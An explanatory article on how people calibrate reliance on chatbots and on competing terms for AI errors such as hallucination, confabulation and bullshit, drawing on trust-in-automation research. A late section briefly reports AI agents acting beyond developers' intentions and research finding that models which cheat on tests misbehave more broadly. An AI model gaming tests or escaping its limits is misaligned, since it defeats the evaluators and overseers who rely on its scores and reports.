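# How the words for AI errors affect trust in chatbots and calibrated reliance on them

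## What is calibrated reliance on a chatbot, and how is it measured?

Calibrated reliance on a chatbot means accepting its answers when they are right, and rejecting or checking them when they are wrong. Researchers first developed the idea for autopilots and factory controllers. It matters for systems such as ChatGPT because they give fluent answers to almost any question, and some of them are false. People disagree about what to call these errors ("hallucination" is the most common name), and critics argue that the name affects how much people trust the system. Testing that claim requires a way to distinguish useful caution from indiscriminate suspicion.

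ChatGPT incorrectly told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile. He was stranded at an airport and missed a conference, according to *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. A consulate could have answered this yes-or-no question.

A chatbot's wrong answer may show no sign of error in its style. The language model inside a chatbot produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model gets these probabilities from training on huge amounts of text, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains, so its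 output has the grammar and tone of that text. Much of the output is also true, but the same procedure can produce both "Australians need a visa" and "Australians do not need a visa", and the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true one. Later training can add to the problem because developers adjust models using the preferences of human raters. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that these raters often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

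### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for trust and reliance goes back to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review written when automation mostly meant cockpits, ships and process control. They define trust as a person's attitude that a machine, or another person, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust very much, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

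People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The older terms for these failures are misuse and disuse. For a chatbot, over-reliance is accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Pollard over-relied, while a traveller who is correctly told "no visa needed" and pays an agency for a visa anyway has under-relied. Calibrated reliance, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", avoids both.

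Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability and distrust when it falls short. They add that trust should also have resolution, meaning that it changes when capability changes, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole. Someone who thinks "this chatbot is right about 80% of the time" may be correct and still have no idea whether the answer on the screen is one of the wrong ones.

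A questionnaire about trust cannot stand in for a measure of reliance. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman scored people on their general complacency towards automation. In the condition where the machine's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores detected 18.7%. One condition of one experiment is weak evidence, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if more trusting people were more easily fooled. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers. A person can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. According to earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who agree with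 an AI's conclusion may also examine its reasoning less closely.

### The judge-advisor experiment

To observe reliance directly, researchers borrowed a design from studies of how people take advice from one another. The participant, called the "judge", sees a question and the answer given by an "advisor", in this case the AI, and then gives a final answer. The experimenters know the correct answers and make sure that the AI gets some questions wrong.

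Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, ran a typical recent example with 192 participants. Each participant worked through eight hard medical questions with a language model's prepared answers on the screen, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could open the links provided, or use a search tool, before committing themselves. The team recorded

- how often the final answer agreed with the AI's, which they could split by whether the AI was right or wrong
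- how often the final answer was correct
- whether the participant checked, by searching or by opening a link
- how confident participants were in their own answers, and how much they said they trusted the AI.

Agreement with the AI is a flawed measure of reliance, because a participant who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed its advice or may have already known the answer. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice, then let the person revise it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of procedure and four asked for an answer only after showing the advice (some papers used both). With a first answer, researchers can calculate the "switch fraction", which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the "weight of advice",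 which is the proportion of the distance towards the AI's number that the person moved. Someone who first guesses 100, sees 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of one half.

Unlike those two measures, two further ratios take account of whether the AI was right, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of questions on which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is the share on which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone with perfectly calibrated reliance scores 1 on both.

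These ratios exclude every question on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, which the older method counts. If both gave the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, only the older method records over-reliance. Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when both are labelled "appropriate reliance". Many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own yet, so the one-step experiment is closer to ordinary use, though experimenters learn less from it.

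### Three users of the same chatbot

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Three people use it. User A accepts every answer. User B accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. User C, who has read alarming stories about chatbots, accepts 40 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Because the questions are yes/no, rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. User B therefore scores 84, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 12 wrong ones.

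| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 (100%) | 72 (90%) | 40 (50%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 (100%) | 8 (40%) | 10 (50%) |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 0 points | 50 points | 0 points |
| Final score | 80 | 84 | 50 |

If a warning made A behave like C, over-reliance would fall by half, and reported trust would presumably fall too. But the score would also drop by 30 points, to chance level, and the gap would stay at zero. C is more suspicious than A but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and rejects both at the same rate. A paper that reported only over-reliance and trust would make the warning look like a success.

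A new word for errors, a warning or a confidence label that lowers trust improves calibration only if acceptance of wrong answers falls by more percentage points than acceptance of right ones. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and the same advice applies to people who want users to trust chatbots less. Experiments do not always collect the data needed to compare the two changes in acceptance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 experiments recorded over-reliance and only eight recorded under-reliance as such, although about ten used the paired ratios described above, which cover both.

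The gap is also an incomplete measure. Suppose User A becomes slightly more careful and now accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The gap rises from zero to 10 points because User A now discriminates somewhat between right and wrong answers. But the score falls from 80 to 76, because right answers are four times as common as wrong ones and each percentage point lost on them has a larger effect. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If accepting a false answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a true one, even the indiscriminate User C does better than the original User A. Visa questions may well be like that, since missing a conference is much worse than making an unnecessary call to a consulate. User B does better than User C whatever the ratio.

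Users' accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the medical experiment, half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the three users took a yes/no test with that mix and kept the same acceptance rates, A and C would both score 50%, while B would score 75%. C's suspicion would make C no less accurate than A. With a chatbot that is right most of the time, the same suspicion would greatly lower C's accuracy, so an accuracy result from an experiment where half the answers are wrong cannot simply be applied to everyday use.

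*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing a person's result with the best result anyone could get by combining that person's own predictions with the AI's. If User A knows nothing about the subject and cannot look anything up, accepting everything is the best policy, and the highest score A can expect is 80. Accepting only 80 answers to match the chatbot's accuracy would do worse. If A picked them at random, A could expect to accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, for a score of 68. To beat 80, a user needs some information about which answers are wrong, from their own knowledge, from checking, or from the chatbot's output.

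### Reliance in real conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this way of measuring reliance fits chatbots imperfectly. Researchers developed it mainly with models that output a single label, but a chatbot's reply may be a page long and contain both a sound argument and a false date. The user may keep half of the page and then ask for more. A long series of conversations has no single point at which a researcher could record the advice as accepted or rejected. In California, for example, a Danish man is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice on his rent, which he blames for his eviction. Sanook (2026), a Thai news site, in its report on the complaint, puts his conversations with the chatbot at more than 600 hours. The allegations are unproven, as Thorsen (2026) notes in *Danish man is suing OpenAI, blaming ChatGPT for his eviction*.

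One way to measure over-reliance is to plant errors and look for them in the finished work. Liu and colleagues gave 77 participants a chatbot with plausible false statements inserted into its output, and asked them to rank survival gear, summarise an article and plan a trip. They measured over-reliance by how much the false statements influenced what people handed in, and also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. Participants who over-relied more tended to skip the initial reading of the task and to paste in whole sections. Some hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot a follow-up question about it, and then accepted it anyway.

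That last pattern is a reason for caution when studying records of real chats. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' next messages in 489,283 exchanges into accepting, checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or offering a different one). "Accepting" covers anyone who carries on without visible objection, including a user who has looked the matter up in another window. Such records show what people typed, but not what they believed or whether the checking worked.

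### A calibrated user and a calibrated model

Engineers also call models "calibrated", but in a different sense. A model is calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% sure should be correct. This is a property of the numbers attached to the output and doesn't involve a user. It is also separate from hedged wording, since a model can write "I'm not sure, but" whether or not its answer is likely to be wrong.

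A calibrated chatbot does not guarantee that users' reliance on it will be calibrated. If the chatbot in the example marks all 100 answers "80% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help User C tell which 20 to reject. Suppose instead that it marks every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 95%. The 95% rating is badly miscalibrated, since none of those answers is correct, but a user who noticed the pattern and rejected everything marked below 99% would score 100.

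## What are chatbot errors called, and what does each word imply?

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means, which complicates any claim that the word changes how much people trust chatbots. They have used it for a helpful technique, for several different faults, and sometimes for statements that are true. The main alternatives are "confabulation", "bullshit", "fabrication" and plain "error" or "mistake". Each suggests a different explanation of what went wrong, and so who was at fault and what a user ought to check.

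### How "hallucination" came to mean a false answer

In computer vision, hallucination was something engineers wanted. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), a review of how researchers define the word, traces one of its early uses to work in 2000 on sharpening low-resolution images. A blurry photograph of a face doesn't contain enough information to recover every eyelash, so the program was designed to guess, filling in pixels that looked right.

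Later work on image captioning and object detection began using "hallucination" as a criticism of systems that reported objects that were not there. Koehn and Knowles made a similar criticism of machine translation in 2017, warning that the output of a neural translation system was "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". Researchers now read this as a description of hallucination.

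According to a review by Maleki and co-authors, hardly anyone outside computer science had defined "hallucination" before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The term then spread quickly through medicine, law and newspapers. OpenAI used it in its technical report on the GPT-4 model and added a footnote about the word, which *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) quotes. In the footnote, OpenAI concedes that the word may suggest human traits and give people wrong ideas about how the model learns, but it continues to use the word in the report. In 2023 "hallucinate" became a word of the year, and Dictionary.com noted a 46% rise in searches for it.

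For their review, Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work dated between January 2013 and October 2023. Of about 3,750 records, 333 defined AI hallucination, either in their own words or by citing an earlier paper. The review found no consistent definition, and some definitions contradicted each other. The team read papers by hand and had to narrow several searches (Google Scholar alone returned 17,000 results), so they probably missed some definitions, but finding more would be unlikely to resolve the disagreement among those they had.

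Even within one field, definitions of hallucination differ. Some translation researchers define it as "fluent but inadequate" output, others as "abnormal and unrelated" output. A smooth translation that drops half the sentence fits the first definition but not the second. In research on summaries, a hallucination is anything inconsistent with the source document, and many researchers also include anything the document does not support. If an article mentions a factory in Lyon and the summary has "Lyon, France", the addition is true, but it is a hallucination under the broader definition because the article never mentioned France.

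Researchers still disagree about what "hallucination" means. In *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues found no accepted definition and proposed a narrow one for their own field. They reserve "hallucination" for small, realistic abnormalities that an AI adds to a scan. They call large, dreamlike additions "delusions" and the omission of a real lesion an "illusion". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination in language models define it as confident incorrectness, roughly what a newspaper reader would take it to mean.

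That paper also re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods on two language models. Most of them measured expressed uncertainty. They gave higher hallucination scores to uncertain answers than to confident false ones, although the paper does not count uncertain answers as hallucinations. A buyer who chose a chatbot by such a score could get one that is worse at admitting ignorance.

### A test for metaphors

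The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry offer a way to judge the competing names. They start from conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson developed in 1980. A metaphor maps parts of something familiar (the source) onto something less familiar (the target). "I'm a little rusty today" works because people know what happens to a machine that stands idle and can apply that knowledge to a skill.

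They argue that a metaphor can fail in three ways. The source may be too unlike the target, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that a snake can kill you. There may be no workable mapping between the two, as they say of "mathematics is poetry". Or the source may be obscure, as in "life is hell", since people disagree about hell and know more about life than about hell. They conclude that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all fail, and prefer to call an answer "inaccurate" or "wrong".

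This test is demanding, and Pantsar and Fabry apply it more strictly to chatbots than their own theory requires. They accept that a good metaphor need not match its target in every respect. A computer virus has no cells, yet people can correctly infer from the name that it copies itself and spreads. But several of their objections rest on a chatbot's lack of conscious experience or a personal past. That reasoning would rule out almost any word borrowed from the mind, including "memory", which engineers have used for decades without much confusion.

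For someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's answer, it matters which features ordinary readers carry over from the error word's original meaning, and whether the chatbot has those features. Pantsar and Fabry argue that readers carry over the wrong ones, but did not test this on readers.

### Hallucination and the stigma objection

A person who hallucinates perceives something without a matching external stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. The word fits chatbot errors in some ways. A false answer may describe a court case or book that does not exist, its style gives no sign that it is false, and calling it a hallucination does not accuse anyone of lying. *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, by the clinicians and health researchers Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), also counts the word's familiarity in its favour before arguing for "confabulation".

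The word "hallucination" misdescribes the mechanism, because a chatbot answering from its training isn't perceiving anything. Pantsar and Fabry add that hallucination belongs to perception, whereas writing a sentence is a kind of action. The same token-by-token procedure produces true and false answers, but a reader who takes the metaphor seriously might infer that the system normally looks at the facts and occasionally sees them wrongly.

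The word "hallucination" fits some other systems better. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper, which sometimes adds words that nobody spoke to its transcripts, especially when the recording is silent or noisy. Whisper transcribes an input, which it can get wrong, so the comparison with hearing voices has some basis, although the paper stresses that the software does not hear anything. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that adds an invented claim to its summary of a document is closer to hallucinating than one that gives a wrong visa rule from its training.

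People who defend "hallucination" usually say it has become a technical term that no longer makes its users think of visions, just as "mouse" no longer makes computer users think of rodents. Pantsar and Fabry reply that some people will miss the metaphor, because chatbots converse well enough for people to believe they have perceptions and intentions. They also suspect a commercial motive, since the word may let companies avoid saying plainly that their products get facts wrong, but they give no evidence of what the companies intended.

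Østergaard and Nielbo made a different objection to "hallucination" in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in 2023. As Maleki and colleagues summarise it, the metaphor links a software fault to a symptom of mental illness, schizophrenia in particular, and so may undermine efforts to reduce stigma. This would be a reason to drop the word even if it had no effect on trust in chatbots. The objection concerns what the public associates with the word, so it isn't answered by the fact that hallucinations also occur in Parkinson's disease and in people who are grieving. It is plausible that headlines about "hallucinating" chatbots make readers think worse of patients, but this is a prediction that needs evidence.

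The stigma objection also applies to some of the replacements. Maleki and colleagues observe that "confabulation" and "delusion" are linked to mental health conditions.

### Confabulation

Confabulation is the production of false memories without any intention to deceive. It is common in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. A patient who has spent a month in hospital may say that he went to the office yesterday, and believe it. Benj Edwards, a journalist at *Ars Technica*, argued in 2023 that "confabulation" was a better metaphor than "hallucination" for ChatGPT's errors because both the errors and confabulation involve "creative gap-filling". Smith and colleagues agree, as do de Boer and colleagues for errors in text.

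The comparison describes how a chatbot produces something plausible where its training gives it little information. It also highlights the effect of leading questions. De Boer and colleagues cite eyewitnesses who "remembered" broken glass after being asked how fast two cars were going when they "smashed" into each other. Similarly, a chatbot asked to explain why vaccines cause autism is more likely to produce a confident falsehood, because the question presents the falsehood as a fact. A user who understood this would learn to leave the expected answer out of the question.

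Smith and colleagues say one advantage of "confabulation" is that it does not imply consciousness. This is doubtful, since patients who confabulate are conscious and typically believe what they are saying. Pantsar and Fabry add that confabulation about the past is a failure to remember one's own life, and a chatbot has no such life to remember. De Boer and colleagues accept most of this, describing the observable behaviour as similar but the underlying mechanisms as fundamentally different.

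By implying a gap in memory, "confabulation" also suggests that the chatbot's other answers come from an intact store of facts, which makes the correct answers seem a little more reliable than they are. Another drawback, which Smith and colleagues concede, is that many people don't know the word. Readers who have to look it up may learn only that the problem has a technical name.

Supporters of the term "confabulation" do not necessarily want users to be warier. Smith and colleagues hope that more accurate language will help "build trust and drive adoption". *Confabulation* (2024), whose subtitle refers to the "surprising value" of hallucinations, recommends the term as a more flexible way to study false outputs and describes some of them as useful.

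Researchers have given "confabulation" at least two narrower technical meanings. According to Xia and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change unpredictably when someone asks the same question again. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* calls an error a confabulation if no change of wording, instruction or settings produces the correct answer, and a "semantic illusion" if some change does.

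These definitions can classify the same error in opposite ways. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a bridge opened, and the correct year is 1932. If the answers vary between 1928, 1932 and 1935 when the question is repeated, and rewording it also produces 1932, the wrong dates are confabulations for Farquhar and colleagues but semantic illusions under the other definition. If the chatbot answers 1930 every time, however the question is worded, the error is too consistent to be a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues, but it is one under the other definition. Asking again can expose the error when the dates vary, but it doesn't expose a consistent error and may even make it look more reliable.

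The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "Confabulation" as a category in its guidance on generative AI. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* contrasts it with Microsoft's category, "Hallucinations", and argues that both are too coarse because each combines quite different patterns, including citations that become less accurate as an answer gets longer, partial analysis that looks complete, and uniform confidence whatever the actual certainty. If that is right, NIST's choice of word matters less than it seems to, because users need different checks for each pattern whatever the label. US agencies also differ in the terms they use. Xia and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in medical devices discusses erroneous outputs but never uses the term "hallucination".

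### Bullshit

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech made without caring whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar cares about the truth and wants to lead people away from it. If a student writes a confident essay without doing the reading, the essay is bullshit even if the student happens to get things right.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term "bullshit" to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which involves indifference to the truth without that intention. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions, and so produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does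 have intentions, they follow from its design, which is to produce text that reads like a person's. They also argue, more tentatively, that it produces hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like a speaker with beliefs.

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) also adopts the term "bullshit" and calls "hallucinations" misleading. It stresses that bullshit need not be false. Of the disputed words, "bullshit" therefore most clearly conveys that a chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same process.

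*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt was describing agents, and a chatbot is not one. Pantsar and Fabry likewise object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda. This objection is not very strong, since the definition of soft bullshit requires only that an intention be absent. A problem with that definition is that a rock also lacks any concern for truth, but Hicks and his co-authors anticipate this and answer that rocks do not produce text that looks like assertion. Pantsar and Fabry have a better argument against hard bullshit, which is that people can describe a program as if it had intentions without this showing that it intends to mislead them.

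It is also unclear whether "indifferent to the truth" describes a finished chatbot. The phrase fairly describes training a model to predict text, but developers then adjust the model with human feedback, and Pantsar and Fabry count factual accuracy among the aims of this stage. The process is imperfect, but a system whose makers select partly for accuracy differs somewhat from Frankfurt's bullshitter. Hicks and his co-authors also argued that "hallucination" encourages a mistaken remedy, connecting the chatbot to real sources. That argument now looks weaker, since De Boer and colleagues list looking up documents before answering among the methods that tie a model's output more closely to evidence.

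"Bullshit" applies to right and wrong answers alike, which is a strength of the word but also a weakness when it serves as advice to users. Someone who took it as a reason to disbelieve everything would behave like User C in the earlier example, while someone who took it as a reason to look things up would do much better. Hicks and his co-authors want people to stop treating correct answers as evidence that the system is trying to tell the truth, which is compatible with either response.

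### Fabrication, error and mistake

Maleki and colleagues collected the alternatives and prefer "fact fabrication", which they think covers many of the same cases without the negative connotations. The term describes an invented reference well, since the title, journal and page numbers are there but no such article exists. A user can also tell from the term what to look up. But "fabricate" usually means to make something up on purpose, and in science fabrication is a form of misconduct, so it is odd to call the word free of negative connotations. The term also fits poorly when a chatbot repeats a popular myth or gets a sum wrong. De Boer and colleagues similarly call a model that reproduces a falsehood from its training data "misinformed" rather than confabulating.

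Maleki and colleagues also like "stochastic parroting", which means repeating patterns from training data without understanding them. The term describes where the text comes from, but it fits invented references less well because they don't appear in the training data.

The plain word "error" implies the least about whether a chatbot has a mind. In Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, Usama Fayyad, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, recommends saying "the model made an error". He argues that people need more trust in these systems and that plain language helps. Like Smith and colleagues, he is not trying to put people off using them.

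Even "error" has misleading associations. To a programmer, an error is often a flaw in the software that someone could find and fix. Pantsar and Fabry point out that a false answer usually involves no malfunction, because the model is doing what its developers built it to do. Hicks and his co-authors object to "mistake" because they think it implies that the system was trying to get the answer right. Few readers will draw that conclusion when a calculator or a sat-nav "makes a mistake", but more may do so when a chatbot apologises for its mistakes in fluent English.

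Tshilidzi Marwala, in a 2025 article for the United Nations University, suggests "prediction error". The term is a useful reminder that the system predicts words, but it is wrong if taken literally. A model that repeats a myth found on thousands of web pages has predicted what people write very well, even though the myth is false.

The more serious complaint about "error" is that it is too general. A typing slip, an outdated price and an imaginary court case are all errors, and readers can't tell from the word that the court case may come with a convincing citation. Writers can be more specific by adding a few words ("cited a case that does not exist"), but this makes headlines longer.

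### Errors and irregularities

In *'AI lost the prompt!'*, Ariso and Bannister (2025) assess the proposed replacements for "hallucination" using a distinction from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *On Certainty*, his late notes on knowledge and doubt, Wittgenstein observed that a mistake fits in with the rest of what a person knows. For example, if someone thinks a train leaves at 9:15 when it leaves at 9:50, everyone can see how he made the mistake. But someone who sincerely denies that he has ever had a body is not mistaken in the same sense. His denial conflicts with certainties that people need before they can argue about anything, so it is hard to know how to answer him.

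Wittgenstein calls this second sort of departure an "irregularity". For example, a chatbot that gave a traveller the wrong visa rule would be making an error, while one that treated the traveller as both alive and dead would be producing an irregularity. Ariso and Bannister argue that users cannot understand irregularities because they break the certainties on which meaningful language depends, and that none of the hundreds of published definitions of AI hallucination accounts for the distinction. They set out criteria for new terms that would cover both errors and irregularities, but do not claim to settle the debate. They also suggest that the most trustworthy systems may be those that recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

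The distinction between comprehensible errors and irregularities is real, and "hallucination" blurs it. Comprehensible errors are the greater problem for reliance because they look like something a competent adviser would say. A reader who cannot make sense of an answer is unlikely to book a flight based on it. An irregularity could still affect trust indirectly, if one absurd reply led a user to reject many sound ones.

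### "Going rogue" and "cheating"

In 2026 the argument moved from what chatbots say to what AI agents do. Agents produce text and also take actions, such as running code or using websites. When agents did things their developers had not intended, journalists wrote that the agents had "gone rogue", and researchers described models as "cheating" on tests. In September the Associated Press warned journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

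The advice angered AI enthusiasts, and Landymore (2026) mocked their reaction in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*. Darth Sahara (2026), a writer for the Russian technology site iXBT, reports in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?") that specialists had a more measured objection, that the advice was too categorical.

Critics of the human vocabulary mostly worry about responsibility. Calling an employee "rogue" implies that the employer had lost control of them, which partly excuses the employer. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word similarly excuses companies such as OpenAI for behaviour that they failed to predict and, as far as he can tell, had not restricted. Anika Collier Navaroli argues similarly in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026). She compares the agents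 to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from an earlier holiday, and asks whether the child had "escaped containment". The comparison makes the agents' behaviour seem less dramatic, but it is less helpful to her wider case, because the child did want something, and "wanting" is one of the words that the Associated Press rules out for AI.

In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, published in the *New York Times*, Weatherby (2026) accepts that some human language is harmless, since asking a chatbot "can you make a workout plan?" does not commit anyone to thinking it is alive. He objects to the word "cheating" because he thinks such language starts in research, spreads to headlines and policy, and feeds panic.

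His article also gives the best reason for keeping the word. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that models which learn to cheat in one area take on the identity of a wrongdoer and then misbehave more broadly. They compared this to Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to live up to it. Even if the comparison is imperfect, it yields a prediction that researchers can test. "The model obtained a high score without doing the task" is more neutral, but it gives readers no reason to expect that the model might also misbehave elsewhere.

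The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. A chess player takes this stance when she says that the computer "wants" her queen, and doing so may help her protect it. Pantsar and Fabry accept that the stance can be useful but deny that it guarantees any understanding. On that view, the value of "cheat" depends on the predictions it supports, and a flat ban on the word would lose the good predictions along with the bad. "Rogue" is less useful because it adds little beyond the claim that the agent escaped control, which is often the point in dispute.

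In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) propose an alternative in which writers describe what people build a system to do, treat people rather than systems as the ones who act, and avoid grand metaphors about thinking. "ChatGPT hallucinated a visa rule" might become "OpenAI's chatbot output a false visa rule, and the traveller relied on it". They admit such sentences can be longer and a little clunky, but the rewritten one mentions the company and the user, which the original omits.

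### What each word should do, if its critics are right

Critics of human terms disagree about whether the terms raise or lower trust. Pantsar and Fabry fear that they lead people to treat a chatbot as a well-informed adviser, which would raise trust. Davis, in the November 2026 opinion piece *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that human terms exaggerate the threat from AI, which would presumably lower trust. Both could be right if the words made a system seem both cleverer and less well-meaning. A questionnaire with a single scale for "trust" might then show no change.

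The predictions in the table are hypotheses that the arguments above do not establish. Some come from the source cited in their cell, and the rest are inferences from the word's ordinary meaning. "Checking" refers to what users do with an answer before they accept it, except in the last row.

| Word | Trust | Blame | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Stays too high, because errors look like lapses in a system that normally sees the facts | Shifts away from the developer, as Pantsar and Fabry suspect | Falls, because lapses seem rare |
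| Confabulation | Becomes better founded and encourages adoption, as Smith and colleagues hope | Softens, because there is no intent to deceive | Rises on obscure topics, where gaps are likely |
| Bullshit | Falls for right and wrong answers alike | Hardens against the system and its maker | Rises for every answer |
| Fabrication | Falls sharply after one case | Hardens, because the word suggests intent | Rises for names, quotations and references |
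| Error or mistake | Resembles trust in other fallible tools | Falls on the developer, as for a faulty product | Rises a little, with no hint of where to look |
| Irregularity | Falls after an absurd answer, perhaps for sound answers too | No clear prediction | Changes little, because users notice the absurdity unaided |
| "Go rogue" or "cheat" | Falls, because the threat seems greater, as Davis implies | Shifts from the company to the system, according to Higgins | Supervision of agents increases; no clear prediction for answers |

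## Does the vocabulary used for AI and its errors change how much people trust it?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested the effect of error words on trust. Such a test would show people the same false answer from a chatbot, tell some that it had "hallucinated" and others that it had "confabulated", "fabricated" something or "made a mistake", and then record which of its later answers each group accepted. Researchers have instead varied the name given to the system, or the amount of human-like language used to describe it. Their results are only indirect evidence about the critics' claim, and they don't all agree.

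Scientific American's opinion article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* recommends the word "bullshit" partly because it should discourage people from attributing human features to ChatGPT. Such arguments assume that human-like wording changes how people see an AI system, an assumption that Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) call "largely unexamined" in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Some researchers have studied how people react to chatbot errors, but to answer other questions. For example, *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares kinds of error and kinds of apology, but not different names for the same error.

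### One error, two names for the system

The closest study to a direct test changed the system's name but kept its error the same. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, asked 286 people to forecast college students' first-year grades over 12 rounds, with a computer's forecast to help in each round. They told half of the participants that the forecasts came from an "algorithmic" system and the other half that they came from an "AI" system. Both groups saw identical forecasts, which were close to perfect except in round six, when the forecast was off by more than 20%. After this error, the AI group rated their confidence in the system at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 57 in the algorithm group. In a second experiment, with 657 people and forecasts of share and cryptocurrency prices, the averages were 67 and 63.

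Candrian and Scherer's explanation is that people expect a rule-following system to repeat its error and a learning system to improve. But participants had read a description of how their system worked as well as its name. They rated the AI at 6.5 and the algorithm at 3.0 on a seven-point scale of how much the system learned and adapted. Someone who has just read that a system learns from data has a reason to expect fewer repeated errors. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" don't come with a factual description of how the system works, so the ten-point difference probably overstates the effect of a name alone.

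The group with more trust in the system did not necessarily trust it too much. The system was nearly perfect in 11 of 12 rounds, so a large loss of confidence after one bad forecast would have been less accurate than a small one.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested names with much less information attached. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "robot", "computer program" and "decision support system", and rated properties of the thing it named, such as complexity and familiarity. In the second, 622 people read a short scenario in which a system (or, for some, a human manager) made a decision about a worker, for instance by evaluating his performance from recorded customer calls. Versions of the same scenario differed only in the name of the decision-maker. The names affected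 how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

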